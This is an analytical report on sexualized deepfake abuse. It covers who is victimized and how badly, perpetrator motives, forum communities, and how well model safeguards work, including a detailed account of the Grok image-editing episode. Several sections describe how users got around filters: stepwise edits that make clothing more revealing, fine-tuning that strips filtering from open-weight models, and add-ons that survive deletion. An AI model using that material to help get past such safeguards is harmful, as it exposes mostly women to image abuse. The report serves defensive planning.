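If a man's case counts as 1 and a woman's as 1.69, the women's 6.6 percent becomes 11.2, which exceeds the men's 9.4. The two are equal when a woman's case counts as about 1.42 (9.4 ÷ 6.6). So if the average woman's case is more than about 1.42 times as serious as the average man's, women bear more of the harm, even in the survey least favourable to that conclusion.

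The choice of harm changes the size of the women's lead.

| Harm used as the weight | Women's likelihood relative to men's (margin of error) | Women's weighted figure | Men's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, a plain count | 1 | 6.6 | 9.4 |
| Damage to intimate relationships | 1.55 (1.14 to 2.11) | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| Harm to mental health | 1.69 (1.40 to 2.04) | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Other abuse by the same perpetrator | 2.0 (1.42 to 2.81) | 13.2 | 9.4 |

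The lower limit for mental health, 1.40, is just below the break-even weight. That weight could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 1.7, given the margin of error on the gender difference in altered images. The data support the conclusion that women bear more harm but don't prove it.

A more serious weakness is that the 1.69 ratio comes from victims of all image-based sexual abuse, most of whom reported no altered image. A woman whose former partner posted a real photograph may have suffered differently from a victim of a fake. The ratio for altered images alone should be higher than 1.69 if men's altered images are more often jokes among friends, and lower if fakes hurt men and women more equally than leaked photographs do. Finding out would take a survey that asks victims of synthetic images about harm separately.

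Men may also understate harm. A Mexican man told the researchers that he had done nothing about his case "so as not to be seen as weak", and someone who feels that way may not report mental health problems in a survey. But weighting by severity covers only victims who know they were targeted. If more women than men are unaware, the survey misses more women, and the argument for putting women first doesn't have to rest on severity alone.

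Planners should base severity weights on what victims report, not on their own sense of who suffers. In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, Eaton, Scott and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each participant saw a computer-generated nude of a Black, East Asian or white woman or man, presented as a victim of deepfake abuse, and rated the harm done by creating and sharing it. Participants rated women as more harmed than men, and male participants saw less harm overall. American participants rated the Black woman as less harmed by the creation of the image than the white or East Asian woman. These ratings are onlookers' opinions and don't suggest that Black women suffer less. A company that asked its own staff to set the weights could easily build the same prejudice into its priorities.

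A group weight is also only for dividing effort when nobody knows the individual cases. It is not a reason to handle a particular man's report more slowly than a woman's.

### What victims say about fake images

Interviews can't produce a ratio like the survey's 1.69, but they can show whether synthetic images cause harm similar to what the survey measured. In June 2024, Flynn and colleagues interviewed 15 Australian victims, 11 women and four men, recruited through a research panel. The victims described anxiety, depression, shame, damaged relationships and fear for their jobs, much as victims of leaked photographs do. This gives some support for applying a weight from the wider category to synthetic images.

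Several of these harms did not depend on how many people saw the image. A woman the researchers call Kim couldn't find out whether her image had spread, and said, "The unknown stuff kills you as much as the image that goes out." Others made decisions about work, clothes and friendships around a threat that the perpetrator had not yet carried out. Women withdrew from social media, stopped posting pictures and grew suspicious of new partners. Kim, who works with children in a small town, also received threats against herself and her mother. Ashanti worried about what a background check for a corporate job would turn up, and whether someone might use the picture against her in 20 years.

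Synthetic images, unlike real ones, left victims having to prove that the pictures were fake. Knowing that they were fake was no comfort to Taylor and Stella, because other people might not believe it. Someone put fake images of Taylor on a subscription page in her name. One of her managers followed the page, and when she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was a side business. Stella's abuser sent her the images and insisted that they showed her and that nobody else could tell the difference. She dreaded explaining them to a male police officer because she didn't know how to prove that the body wasn't hers.

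The interviews do not show how common any of this is. Everyone interviewed knew about the abuse and was willing to discuss it for up to an hour, which favours serious cases, and four men are too few to compare with 11 women. The survey also included victims who reported no effect. Its questionnaire had no box for "no impact", but victims could choose "other" for the harm they had suffered and explain why. In about three quarters of the 274 explanations that the researchers coded, victims wrote that there had been no effect. Relying on the interviews alone would lead a planner to give every case a high weight, while relying on the survey alone would leave out the burden of proof, which it did not ask about.

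### Sexuality, age and country

The largest difference between groups in the survey was by sexuality and gender identity. Among LGBTQ+ respondents, 38.5 percent had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse, compared with 20.5 percent of other respondents, and the rates for LGBTQ+ men and women were almost the same. LGBTQ+ respondents were also 1.69 times as likely to say that their physical health had suffered. Umbach and colleagues suggest several causes, including discrimination, heavier use of online dating and the use of images to expose someone's sexuality. Age may account for part of the gap, since younger adults are more likely to describe themselves as LGBTQ+ and also report more abuse.

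LGBTQ+ people were roughly a tenth of the sample and about a fifth of the victims, so they were targeted at a higher rate, but most victims were not LGBTQ+. The higher rate hardly affects the ranking of a safeguard that protects everyone in the same way. It matters when a safeguard works less well for some people, for example when a reporting form requires a victim to involve the police or family members who do not know that he is gay.

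Reported abuse falls sharply with age, from about 33 percent of people under 35 to 19.7 percent of those aged 35 to 49 and about 13.5 percent of those over 50. The difference in current risk is larger, because these are lifetime figures, and people aged 18 to 24 reported more abuse in at most seven years of adulthood than people over 65 did in at least 47. Estimates for teenagers differ sixfold. Thorn's figure is 6 percent for ages 13 to 20, while Flynn and colleagues cite a survey in which 36.3 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds said that someone had used AI to make sexual images of them. Until someone explains this difference, planners can safely say that young people face the most risk, but not how much.

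The gender pattern differs by country. Across the ten countries, men and women reported abuse about equally often, at 22.7 and 22.3 percent. In South Korea, 24.0 percent of women and 13.6 percent of men reported it, making women 1.77 times as likely to be victims. In Belgium, men reported it more often than women, at 18.4 and 13.4 percent. These differences don't show in the combined figure because most of its weight comes from the United States and Mexico, where the rates for men and women are close. A company that used the international average to plan for South Korea would underestimate the share of victims who are women. However, Umbach and colleagues think that the people who declined to take part in South Korea may help to explain the gender difference there.

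These differences are for image-based sexual abuse as a whole. They are a reasonable starting point for synthetic images, but the gender results show how much one form of abuse can differ from the overall pattern.

### Celebrities and private people

Planners should assume by default that victims are private people, and the case for this does not depend on the 4chan evidence. Hardly any of the 16,693 adults in the ten-country survey can have been famous. The survey's lowest figure was the 1.2 percent who reported that a deepfake video of them had been created. In a country of 50 million adults, that rate would mean 600,000 people, or 100,000 after subtracting a full percentage point for false answers. Both numbers are far larger than the 2,700 celebrities that Cui and colleagues found.

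Celebrity cases attract attention for reasons that have little to do with how common they are. The same names keep coming up, with ten celebrities accounting for 15.7 percent of the celebrity items on the board and fifty for 38.4 percent. Their images spread across many threads and reach the press, whereas an image of a private person rarely leaves the thread where someone asked for it, and that person may never see it.

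That concentration makes famous people comparatively easy to protect. A developer can draw up a list of fifty names in an afternoon, and it would cover about 17 percent of everything Cui and colleagues found, but it would protect only those fifty people. No list can cover private victims, because nobody knows in advance who they will be, so a safeguard for them has to work on a face the system has never seen.

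Public figures still deserve protection of their own, because abusing them also harms other people. Shultz and colleagues cite research by HateAid, a German organisation, in which 22 percent of women politicians affected by digital violence had considered leaving politics. The figure covers insults and threats as well as images, but when a woman leaves parliament for such a reason, her voters lose their representative. A sensible plan would add a list of public figures' names as a cheap supplement, and judge its main safeguards by how well they protect a woman whom only her classmates or colleagues would recognise.

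## How to read the evidence on who makes the images and why

A safeguard protects a woman from her classmates or colleagues only if it changes what they do. Some people make these images for a laugh, some for revenge and some for money, and some would give up more easily than others. Evidence about them comes from three sources, each of which misses some kinds of offender: surveys in which people admit what they have done, interviews with a few offenders, and forums where makers talk to one another.

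### Admissions in a three-country survey

In 2026 Rebecca Umbach, Nicola Henry and three colleagues published a survey of 7,231 adults in *Computers in Human Behavior*. A market research company recruited about 2,400 people each in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States from its online panels. The researchers chose these countries because of evidence that traffic to deepfake pornography is high there, so the survey's rates may overstate those in other countries.

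Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, reports that 3.2 percent of respondents admitted creating, sharing or threatening to share AI-made sexual images of someone without permission. Another 1.4 percent had done the same with images altered without AI, 0.5 percent were unsure whether AI was used, and 0.3 percent had threatened to share an altered image that did not exist. The sharing question covered only what respondents had done to other adults since turning 18, so the survey does not capture cases such as a 16-year-old who nudifies a classmate.

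The rate was 6.1 percent in the United Kingdom, 3.5 percent in Australia and 2.6 percent in the United States. The combined rate of 3.2 percent fits these figures if the researchers weighted countries by population, which gives the United States more than three quarters of the weight. A British regulator who quoted the combined rate would understate the British rate by about half.

People who had created images most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off. People who had shared them most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. But 22 percent of creators and 26 percent of sharers wanted to destroy the target's reputation, and 12 percent of creators and 20 percent of sharers did it for money. The most common targets were current or former sexual partners.

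The country rates imply that only about 290 of the 7,231 respondents admitted anything. That makes the margin of error on the 22 percent about five points either way, and wider if only some of the 290 had created images, so the difference between 22 and 26 percent is too small to interpret. The survey does support the rougher conclusion that wanting to do harm is a common motive but not the usual one.

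The role of money is less clear. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), summarising earlier research, lists financial gain as one of the primary motives, but in the survey it is a minority motive. Both could be right, because people who run nudification services do it for money, but a panel of ordinary adults will include hardly any of them and many more of their potential customers.

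In the same survey, 18 percent of respondents had deliberately viewed AI-made sexual images of celebrities, influencers or ordinary people. That is between five and six viewers for every person who admitted abuse. Twenty-nine percent of men had viewed such images, compared with 8 percent of women. The most common reason was curiosity, followed by sexual gratification and amusement.

### Limits of self-report

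Surveys can miss offenders who deny what they did, and victims who don't know what happened to them. If half of offenders denied it, the true rate would be 6.4 percent instead of 3.2. False admissions inflate the rate, as false reports do in victim surveys. An error rate of 1 percent would lower the 3.2 percent rate to 2.2, and the American rate from 2.6 to 1.6. Nobody has measured either error, so planners can't be much more precise than "a few percent."

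Careless answers can also create false differences between groups. Hedrih reports that men, younger people, non-white respondents and people with a disability were more likely to admit abuse, although the gap between white and non-white respondents disappeared in the United Kingdom once the researchers adjusted for other traits. Suppose that 2 percent of people have committed abuse, with no difference between those who have a disability and those who don't, and that one respondent in 100 ticks boxes at random. Half of the random tickers will claim a disability and half will admit abuse. In a sample where 20 percent of people really have a disability, the reported rate would be 3.2 percent among people with a disability and 2.3 percent among everyone else, even though the true rates are the same. The gender difference is better supported, because men also outnumber women among perpetrators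 in other surveys and in studies of online posts.

The figures also don't show a trend. In the ten-country survey, 1.0 percent of adults said in 2023 that they had created deepfake pornography, but that question left out sharing and threats. An older survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* cites, found a perpetration rate of around 8 percent, counting any digitally altered image. In the 2026 survey, all the kinds of altered image add up to 5.4 percent at most. It would be wrong to conclude from these numbers that abuse has tripled or that it has fallen by a third.

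More sharers reported sharing images of men (56 percent) than of women (41 percent), which conflicts with the content audits. If about half of the 290 had shared an image, chance could produce a gap of nearly that size. The rest may come from differences in who is willing to admit sharing. A man who put a friend's face on a sexual picture for a stag party may think of it as a prank and report it, while a man who secretly makes images of women at work has good reason not to. The survey would then overstate the share of male targets even if every admission were true. It also counts each sharer once, whether he shared one image or 500, so the 56 percent does not measure how many of the images in circulation show men. Döring and Le (2026) report that analyses of social media posts about deepfake abuse find that most perpetrators are men and most victims are women.

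### The wider pattern of abuse

Umbach and Henry surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries about whether they had committed image-based sexual abuse of any kind. More than 1 in 10 admitted at least one act, and most of those had committed more than one. Men, young people and LGBTQ+ respondents admitted it more often. The most common reason, for both men and women, was that they thought it was funny.

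Joking is an old excuse that people also give for sharing real photographs. Experimenting with the technology seems to be the newer motive. The overlap between making fakes and sharing real photographs matters because someone blocked by a filter from making a fake may have a real photograph to send instead. Former partners are especially likely to have one.

Nearly half of the respondents had received or come across non-consensual intimate images of somebody else, and most people thought that sharing them should have some consequence. So a group chat should, in principle, include people who would object, but the interviews suggest that they seldom do.

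### Interviews with ten perpetrators

For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, researchers interviewed ten perpetrators, eight men and two women, in the same project as the 15 Australian victims. A recruitment company found the perpetrators by writing to people in its database, and they received a small payment. Their average age was 37, so the sample does not represent teenage boys well.

The researchers identified four motives: money, curiosity, causing harm and the approval of friends. Only victims mentioned money, and only perpetrators mentioned curiosity. Four victims had met someone online who then demanded payment to keep fake images from their friends, but no such extortionist volunteered for an interview. One perpetrator said trying out a tool gave him "a little God like buzz", a pleasure the victims could not see.

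Curiosity was seldom the only motive, since all ten had shared images as well as made them. Louis wanted his friends to admire his skill, and said none of them told him not to send the pictures. In another case, up to 20 members of an online group edited pictures from a woman's subscription account. A couple of them raised concerns, but the rest decided it was acceptable to target her because she had posted the originals herself.

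Revenge was a motive only where a relationship had ended or someone had turned down an advance. Eugene, whose boyfriend had cheated on him, put fake nudes of the man on three dating apps and avoided photographs that others could trace to him. Jesse sent altered images of a former partner to workplace chat groups and one that included her adult daughter. He knew he might harm her and described himself as "out of control" with anger.

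Most of the ten thought this kind of abuse could be harmful, but not in their own case. Idris objected to realistic images spread to damage someone's reputation, and he didn't think his own joke about a friend fit that description. Australia's regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, interviewed 16 perpetrators and 12 frontline workers about image-based abuse in general. Its report, *Image-based abuse perp motivations*, describes the same habits of playing down the act and blaming the victim. Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *'It's still abuse'*, found that the wider public also judges cases differently depending on who is depicted and how the image is used.

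Ten interviews can show that a motive exists and how people excuse it, but not that a motive nobody mentioned is rare. If a tenth of all offenders were extortionists, a random sample of ten offenders would include none of them about one time in three, and these ten were volunteers rather than a random sample.

### Forums: requesters, makers, teachers and promoters

Forum posts let researchers study people who are unlikely to join a survey panel. Medeiros and colleagues analysed posts and comments made from June to November 2025. These included 282,154 comments from 4chan threads devoted to making synthetic intimate images, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities for AI-made sexual content. They did not look at the images. They read and coded 400 of the 4chan comments by hand, then trained software to label the rest by what the commenter was doing.

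In most of the 4chan posts, people praised one another's pictures, argued about tools or discussed the threads themselves. About 81,000 posts shared images, and about 26,000 asked for images or for the means to make them. Only 3,659, or 1.3 percent, came from people acting as teachers, who posted guides and answered beginners' questions.

Only 62 of the 17,702 requests for images in these threads received a reply that the researchers counted as fulfilling them. The software misses some replies, so the true number is probably higher. More than a fifth of requests succeeded on the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, but that board exists for requests, whereas these threads attract people who want to make images themselves. Medeiros and colleagues think that people whose requests fail may learn to make the images or turn to a nudification service.

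The researchers see teachers as the best targets for disruption. Among the few users who posted under a name, 71 began posting images after first appearing in some other role, and 40 of those 71 had exchanged messages with a teacher beforehand. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers don't report how many named users talked to a teacher and never posted an image, and anyone who spends months in these threads is likely to meet a teacher eventually. Named users also wrote less than 5 percent of the posts. The finding does show that people's roles change, since 66 of the 71 started out just chatting.

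On Reddit, about two thirds of the 1,543 users who mentioned a commercial nudification service had posted a referral link, which typically earns credits for making more images. Few kept promoting for long. In October 2025 one service reserved the right to cancel its users' credits, and promotion of it dwindled until most mentions were complaints about lost credits. Some users moved to other services. Many promoters seem to be customers working for small rewards, and they may stop if the rewards end.

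After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, mentions of tools on 4chan rose briefly in July and August, which Medeiros and colleagues read as possible displacement. Their data begin in June, after the ban, so they can't show whether mentions rose above the earlier level. One user's complaint is more informative. He wrote that members now had to make private replacements, and that he couldn't find add-ons for two celebrities he wanted. For him, the ban made creating images slower and limited whom he could depict, but it didn't stop him.

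The same month, the United States passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the federal law on distribution and removal. Forum users knew about it and were mostly unimpressed. When one asked whether the authorities had arrested anyone, another said no and pointed out that people were still posting celebrity fakes every day. Others moved their most extreme images into encrypted groups, which they believed the law did not reach. The data end six months before platforms' duty to remove images took effect in May 2026, so these users were reacting to only part of the law. Still, their behaviour suggests that committed users respond to a new law by sharing images elsewhere.

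### Tests of warnings and messages

If many offenders believe that a fake or a joke does no harm, correcting that belief might stop some of them. To do this, a team at University College Cork built an online exercise of about ten minutes that uses three short stories to build empathy with victims and challenge myths about the images. University College Cork's *World-first tool reduces harmful engagement with AI-generated explicit images* (2026) reports the team's finding that people who engage with such images tend to believe six myths. Two of these are that an image does harm only if viewers think it is real, and that public figures are legitimate targets. Idris's defence of his joke is close to the first.

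*Deepfake/Real Harms* reports three preregistered experiments with 1,628 people. Belief in the myths fell. Intentions to watch, share or create synthetic intimate images fell in part, and the drop in intentions to watch persisted at follow-ups between a week and a month later.

The press release's title goes further than the experiments, which measured what people said they would do. Someone who has just read three stories about suffering victims can guess which answer the researchers hope for. The lasting effect was on watching, but the formula for harm prevented depends mainly on making and sharing. The team had tried the exercise on adults and university students but not on secondary school pupils, according to University College Cork's *Our Intervention*. A school could reasonably use the exercise because it is free and short, but a planner should not enter a large effect for it in the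 formula.

An Australian experiment came closer to measuring behaviour. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* describes a fake website that offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The researchers randomly divided 528 men aged 18 to 32 who tried to enter into groups. One group went straight to the landing page, another saw a text warning that sharing sexual images of people who appear under 18 is illegal, and the rest saw the same warning with an animation.

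A company testing its own warning needs a comparison group that sees no warning, and it needs to count what people do next. In this study, 60 percent of the men who saw no warning tried to go further, so 40 percent stopped without one. A company that showed everyone a warning and saw 40 percent of users leave might announce a success even if the warning had changed nothing. Even a good result on such a site would apply only loosely to nudification, because these men were warned about images of minors, and many people who nudify a colleague don't believe they are breaking any law.

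### Four types of perpetrator

The evidence supports sorting perpetrators into four rough types. In the table, "friction" means anything that makes an image slower, harder or more expensive to make, such as a refusal or the loss of an app. The ratings are inferred from motives and behaviour, since no study has compared how the types respond to friction.

| Type | Friction | Warnings | Penalties | Removal |
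|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious or joking users | Large effect | Some effect | Some, if they know the law | Small |
| Partners seeking revenge or control | Some | Small | Some, if police act | Some |
| Extortionists | Small | None | Small | Small |
| Committed producers | Small | None | Small while they are anonymous | Some, if it covers tools and guides |

**Curious or joking users** are probably the most numerous. Several interviewees said they were surprised at how easy the tools were to use, and people drawn in by that ease may well stop if the tools become harder to use. A refusal that includes a sentence about the person in the photograph would combine friction with a warning. Removal comes too late in most of these cases because people in the group chat have already seen the image.

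**Partners seeking revenge or control** target a particular person and often hold real photographs of them, so if fakes are blocked they may send a real photograph instead. Delay might help with someone like Jesse, who was later surprised at how far he had gone. Penalties have more effect on partners than on forum users, because victims can often name the culprit, and Eugene's care over traceable photographs shows that he had thought about being caught. But perpetrators have to believe they will be punished. None of the ten perpetrators had faced any legal sanction, and three of the victims had gone to the police without result.

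**Extortionists** include strangers, who targeted four of the interviewed victims, and people who threaten someone they know. According to Policing Insight, 4.8 percent of adults in a ten-country survey admitted to sexual extortion, and few of them are likely to be professional criminals. Safeguards on image creation could not have stopped the 0.3 percent who threatened people with altered images that did not exist. Extortionists who want money are most vulnerable when they try to collect it. Getting advice to victims quickly and having platforms shut down the accounts making threats could plausibly do more than any filter, though none of these studies tested either measure.

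**Committed producers** have the skill to work around a refusal and an audience that rewards them for it. They depend on one another for add-ons, guides, and answers to questions. Removing those resources won't stop an expert, but it may keep a newcomer from becoming one. Friction therefore has a second benefit, because some curious users would otherwise later become producers.

Perpetrators don't always fit one of these types. The man who targeted Hannah Grundy was a close friend, like many private abusers, but he posted for an audience of strangers, like a committed producer. The Minnesota man who nudified photos of about 80 women made no known threat and wasn't trying to entertain friends. People who make images for themselves are the least likely to appear in this evidence, and only making the images harder to create or penalizing their creation could deter them before somebody finds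 the files.

The number of perpetrators of each type is also a poor guide to how much each type matters. If 95 of every 100 makers depicted one person each and the other five depicted 40 each, those five would account for 200 of the 295 victims, or about two thirds. A perpetrator survey would show that 95 percent of offenders were occasional users, but a planner who spent 95 percent of the budget on them would reach only about a third of the victims. Severity could shift the balance again, since a former partner's campaign aimed at someone's family and employer may do more damage than dozens of images that never leave a forum. Before choosing a safeguard for a type, a planner therefore needs an estimate of how many victims its members have and how badly those victims are hurt. Counts of images per user on public forums give a starting point for committed producers, but nobody has yet published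 one for the other three types.

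## Judging safeguards built into image and video models

People who make these images out of curiosity or as a joke are the most likely to give up when the process becomes slow or awkward. Developers of image and video models can make it harder at several points, but how much they can do depends mainly on whether they keep the model's files private. A company that does can refuse requests, check the results and close accounts, but it can do none of these things once it publishes the files.

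### Six safeguards and where they act

The earliest safeguard is to leave sexual images out of the training data, the captioned pictures a model learns from. According to Ding and colleagues, a 2019 nudification app could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on images of women. Filtering is less dependable than this example suggests, because a model can combine things it learned separately. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual images may merge the two, even if its training data contains no abuse images. Child-safety groups therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to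 follow their recommendations.

After training a model, a developer can teach it to refuse certain requests. The developer can also use concept removal, or "unlearning", to alter the model so that it no longer produces a particular kind of picture.

Filters are programs that run separately from the model. One checks the request and any uploaded photo, and another checks the finished picture before the user receives it. A company can update these filters without retraining the model. It can also set rules for editing photos of real people, such as barring its assistant from ever making their clothing more revealing, whatever the user says about consent.

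How a company releases a model is also a safeguard. In a closed release, the model's files never leave the company's servers. In a staged release, a few users get a feature first, and the company widens access after fixing any problems they run into. Sites where people share fine-tuned add-ons can also refuse to host any that reproduce a real person's likeness.

| Safeguard | While the company runs the model | Once the files are public |
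|---|---|---|
| Sexual images left out of training data | Explicit results are harder to get | Lasts until someone trains the model on the missing material |
| Refusal training and concept removal | Stop many requests | Users can train them away, though newer methods make this slower |
| Filters on requests and results | The company can tighten them at any time | None, because users can run the model without them |
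| Rules on photos of real people | As good as the filters that enforce them | None |
| Staged or closed release | The company can pause or withdraw a feature | A staged start helps only until publication, which nobody can reverse |
| Hosting rules for add-ons | Seldom needed, since most users cannot attach their own files | Make add-ons harder to find, but copies may survive elsewhere |

### The Grok case

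Grok is a mainstream assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X, so its owners could use every safeguard in the middle column. The fullest chronology is in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports an investigation under Canadian privacy law. From about April 2025, users could ask the public @Grok account to edit photographs. In July, xAI introduced a model that better preserved the face in the original photo. On December 23 and 24, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the site, including other people's.

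Photo editing was therefore eight months old when the scandal began. The button cannot be the whole explanation either, because it sent users to Grok's separate website, while most of the reported abuse went through the public account. Publicity probably mattered as much. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, date the surge to December 31, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The account published 311,762 images in the nine days before that post and over 4.4 million in the nine days after.

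The best-known estimate of the abuse comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced between December 29 and January 8 and, with the help of AI, classified 12,995 of them as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. If the same share held across the estimated total of 4.6 million images, Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute. The sample also contained 101 sexualized images of children, which implies about 23,000 in all. Because the sample had so few of these images, that number could range from 19,000 to 28,000 by chance alone.

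The 3 million figure depends much more on what the Center counted as sexualized than on chance. The Center counted images of anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It did not check whether the person was real or had agreed. Conger and colleagues counted only sexualized images of women and found at least 1.8 million. Both totals surely include some harmless pictures, but even a small fraction of either would be a very large number. For comparison, the largest forum for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

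xAI had safeguards before all this happened. Its terms banned pornographic depictions of real people, and it filtered both requests and results, partly by checking for particular words. Its privacy assessment did consider misuse, but it relied on limiting what people could do without logging in and rated the occasional sexualized deepfake as a "low" risk. The Commissioner found that xAI had not considered that a large number of users might make such images. It had prepared for a few determined offenders, and the crowd that arrived probably consisted largely of people who thought they were joking.

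X and xAI began investigating on December 28. On January 8 they limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers and blocked requests to the account for sexualized images of identifiable people. xAI told the Commissioner that it extended the block to its app and website on January 14. Conger and colleagues reported on January 22 that the app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. They also reported that the public account mostly ignored requests for bikinis by then but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports, citing a Wired investigation, that dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website in June.

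The restrictions seem to have reduced the abuse. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Grok images sampled around the turn of the year showed people in minimal attire. By January 13 and 14, the share was close to 10 percent. Public outrage and fading novelty may account for some of the drop, but the drop is what one would expect if many users were only curious.

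The Canadian Commissioner recommended in June that the companies suspend the image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked. They declined but agreed to give the Commissioner an annual audit by an independent third party, with statistics on how well the safeguards perform.

The European Commission announced a formal investigation of X on January 26 (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026), and it is still open. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission is examining whether X did so for Grok, and whether it submitted a dedicated risk report before adding Grok's functions to the platform. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. The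 Commission had not announced an outcome when she published this on December 3. It accepted corrective measures from X in July, but those concern an unrelated fine of €120 million (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026).

Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November. X replied that offenders had worked to get around its safeguards and that it had promptly tightened them.

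### What still got through

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* covers the weeks after the restrictions, from February 19 to March 27, 2026. X had declined the researchers' request for data, so they used ten accounts to collect recent public conversations with Grok at random times of day. Of the about 2 million conversations they gathered, 51,477 contained an image Grok had made, and the images were still available for 50,041 of these. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations. A person checked each one and confirmed 1,526 in which a user had asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok had produced it.

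The rate of abusive conversations is 3.05 percent, or 2.94 percent without the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture. The two figures reflect different definitions, not a margin of error. Missing images are a bigger source of doubt, since X or the users may have deleted the worst ones. If all 1,436 unavailable conversations had been abusive, which is very unlikely, the rate would be 5.8 percent.

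Feminine-presenting people made up 80.9 percent of those depicted, and the labels for this matched human judgement almost perfectly. The study classed 22.7 percent as private individuals, but this figure is weak because only 52 percent of the AI model's labels for public role were correct. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* describes the 22.7 percent as a conservative estimate, because some people labelled as content creators may be private individuals.

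A filter that checks only for nudity would have missed many of these cases. The most common request, to make someone's clothing more revealing, appeared in 60.4 percent of the cases, and 54.1 percent involved a change into a sexualized outfit. About three quarters combined two or more kinds of change. Each step may look like ordinary photo editing, and the result may contain no nudity. Word filters have the same problem, because the abuse lies in the combination of a real person, a series of edits and a sexualized result.

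A better check would compare the finished picture with the original photograph and consider the whole conversation, but it would also raise false alarms. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 image conversations are abusive, and that a stricter check catches 27 of them but also stops 5 percent of the other 970. It would block almost 50 harmless edits, nearly two for every abusive one. These false alarms are easy to defend, because a user whose edit is refused loses a few minutes, far less than a woman may lose if her picture gets out.

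The study also suggests that refusing to sexualize any photo of a real person would block few people from using photos of themselves. Only 57 of the 1,526 successful requests even claimed to come from the person depicted, so at most about one in 27 came from people using their own photos. Companies cannot verify those claims of consent, and the Canadian Commissioner accepted that doing so may be impractical on a general-purpose service.

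Closing accounts would help too. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and nine of them were responsible for 20.3 percent, or about 34 cases each. Since X had restricted the feature to subscribers by then, these users should have been paying customers whom the company could identify. Closing accounts could not replace a filter, because most of the 839 appeared only once. But it would have reached the repeat users, who accounted for more than half of the cases.

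### Open-weight models and their add-ons

None of these measures works on a model that runs on a user's own computer, and most of the material on 4chan seems to come from such models. Cui and colleagues used a commercial detector to guess which model had made each item in their collection. It attributed 42.4 percent of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family, open-weight models first released by Stability AI. It attributed 66.5 percent of the videos to one open-weight video model and 7.3 percent to the next most common. Together, the Stable Diffusion family and the leading video model accounted for about half of the roughly 21,700 items the detector assessed.

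These shares are based on the detector's best guesses, and the researchers left out 2,363 photographs in which only the clothing had been replaced, because the detector often classifies such images as real. Nudification services sell this kind of partial edit, so the shares can't be used to determine how many of those services run on open-weight models.

Hosting sites have tried to limit add-ons by deleting them. Cui and colleagues found links to 1,451 sexual models and add-ons, 864 of which reproduced a particular person. Nearly all came through a single archive site. The original host had deleted 63.0 percent of the models on that site at least once, yet people could still download them. Deletion therefore often fails to remove a file from circulation, but the exact failure rate is unknown because the researchers counted only working links and so missed any file that had vanished for good.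 They conclude that hosts should put more effort into stopping such files before publication than into deleting them afterwards. Late deletion also has some effect, since one forum user complained that he could no longer find two add-ons after Civitai's ban.

### Whether training-time safeguards last

Creţu and colleagues ran the most direct test of filtering. They trained image models from scratch on public datasets, with and without pictures of children. They then measured how easily each model could generate a child wearing glasses, a harmless substitute for illegal images of children.

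The first difficulty was finding the pictures to remove. Of more than 20 automatic methods tested, the best detected 94 percent of the images of children. In a dataset of billions, the 6 percent it missed would still be millions of images. A model trained on the filtered data could still produce the target picture, and users were very likely to get it within 12 attempts. Filtering did make the children in these pictures look at least six years older than those from the unfiltered model.

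Further training on a fairly small set of ordinary pictures of children then removed most of that protection. The filtered model now needed about as many attempts as the unfiltered one, and the age gap shrank to two years. The same approach worked even when filtering had been perfect. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering children out gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. Filtering also made the models worse at harmless tasks. They had more trouble drawing a playground and were less likely to show a young woman when asked for a woman or a mother.

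These results concern the removal of one concept, children, rather than sexual images. The evidence on removing sexual images is more encouraging but less controlled. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and that people who made sexual images found the model unhelpful and complained. The company appears to have gone back to including such images with SDXL, released in July 2023. SDXL is now the most common base for the add-ons that Cui and colleagues collected.

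Users who disliked version 2.0 could keep using the older version, so few of them had a reason to repair the filtered one. If every available model had been filtered, more people would have tried. We therefore can't conclude that the filter worked or that dropping it caused the later abuse. The developers of the leading video model also reported removing inappropriate content from its training data, and users adapted it anyway.

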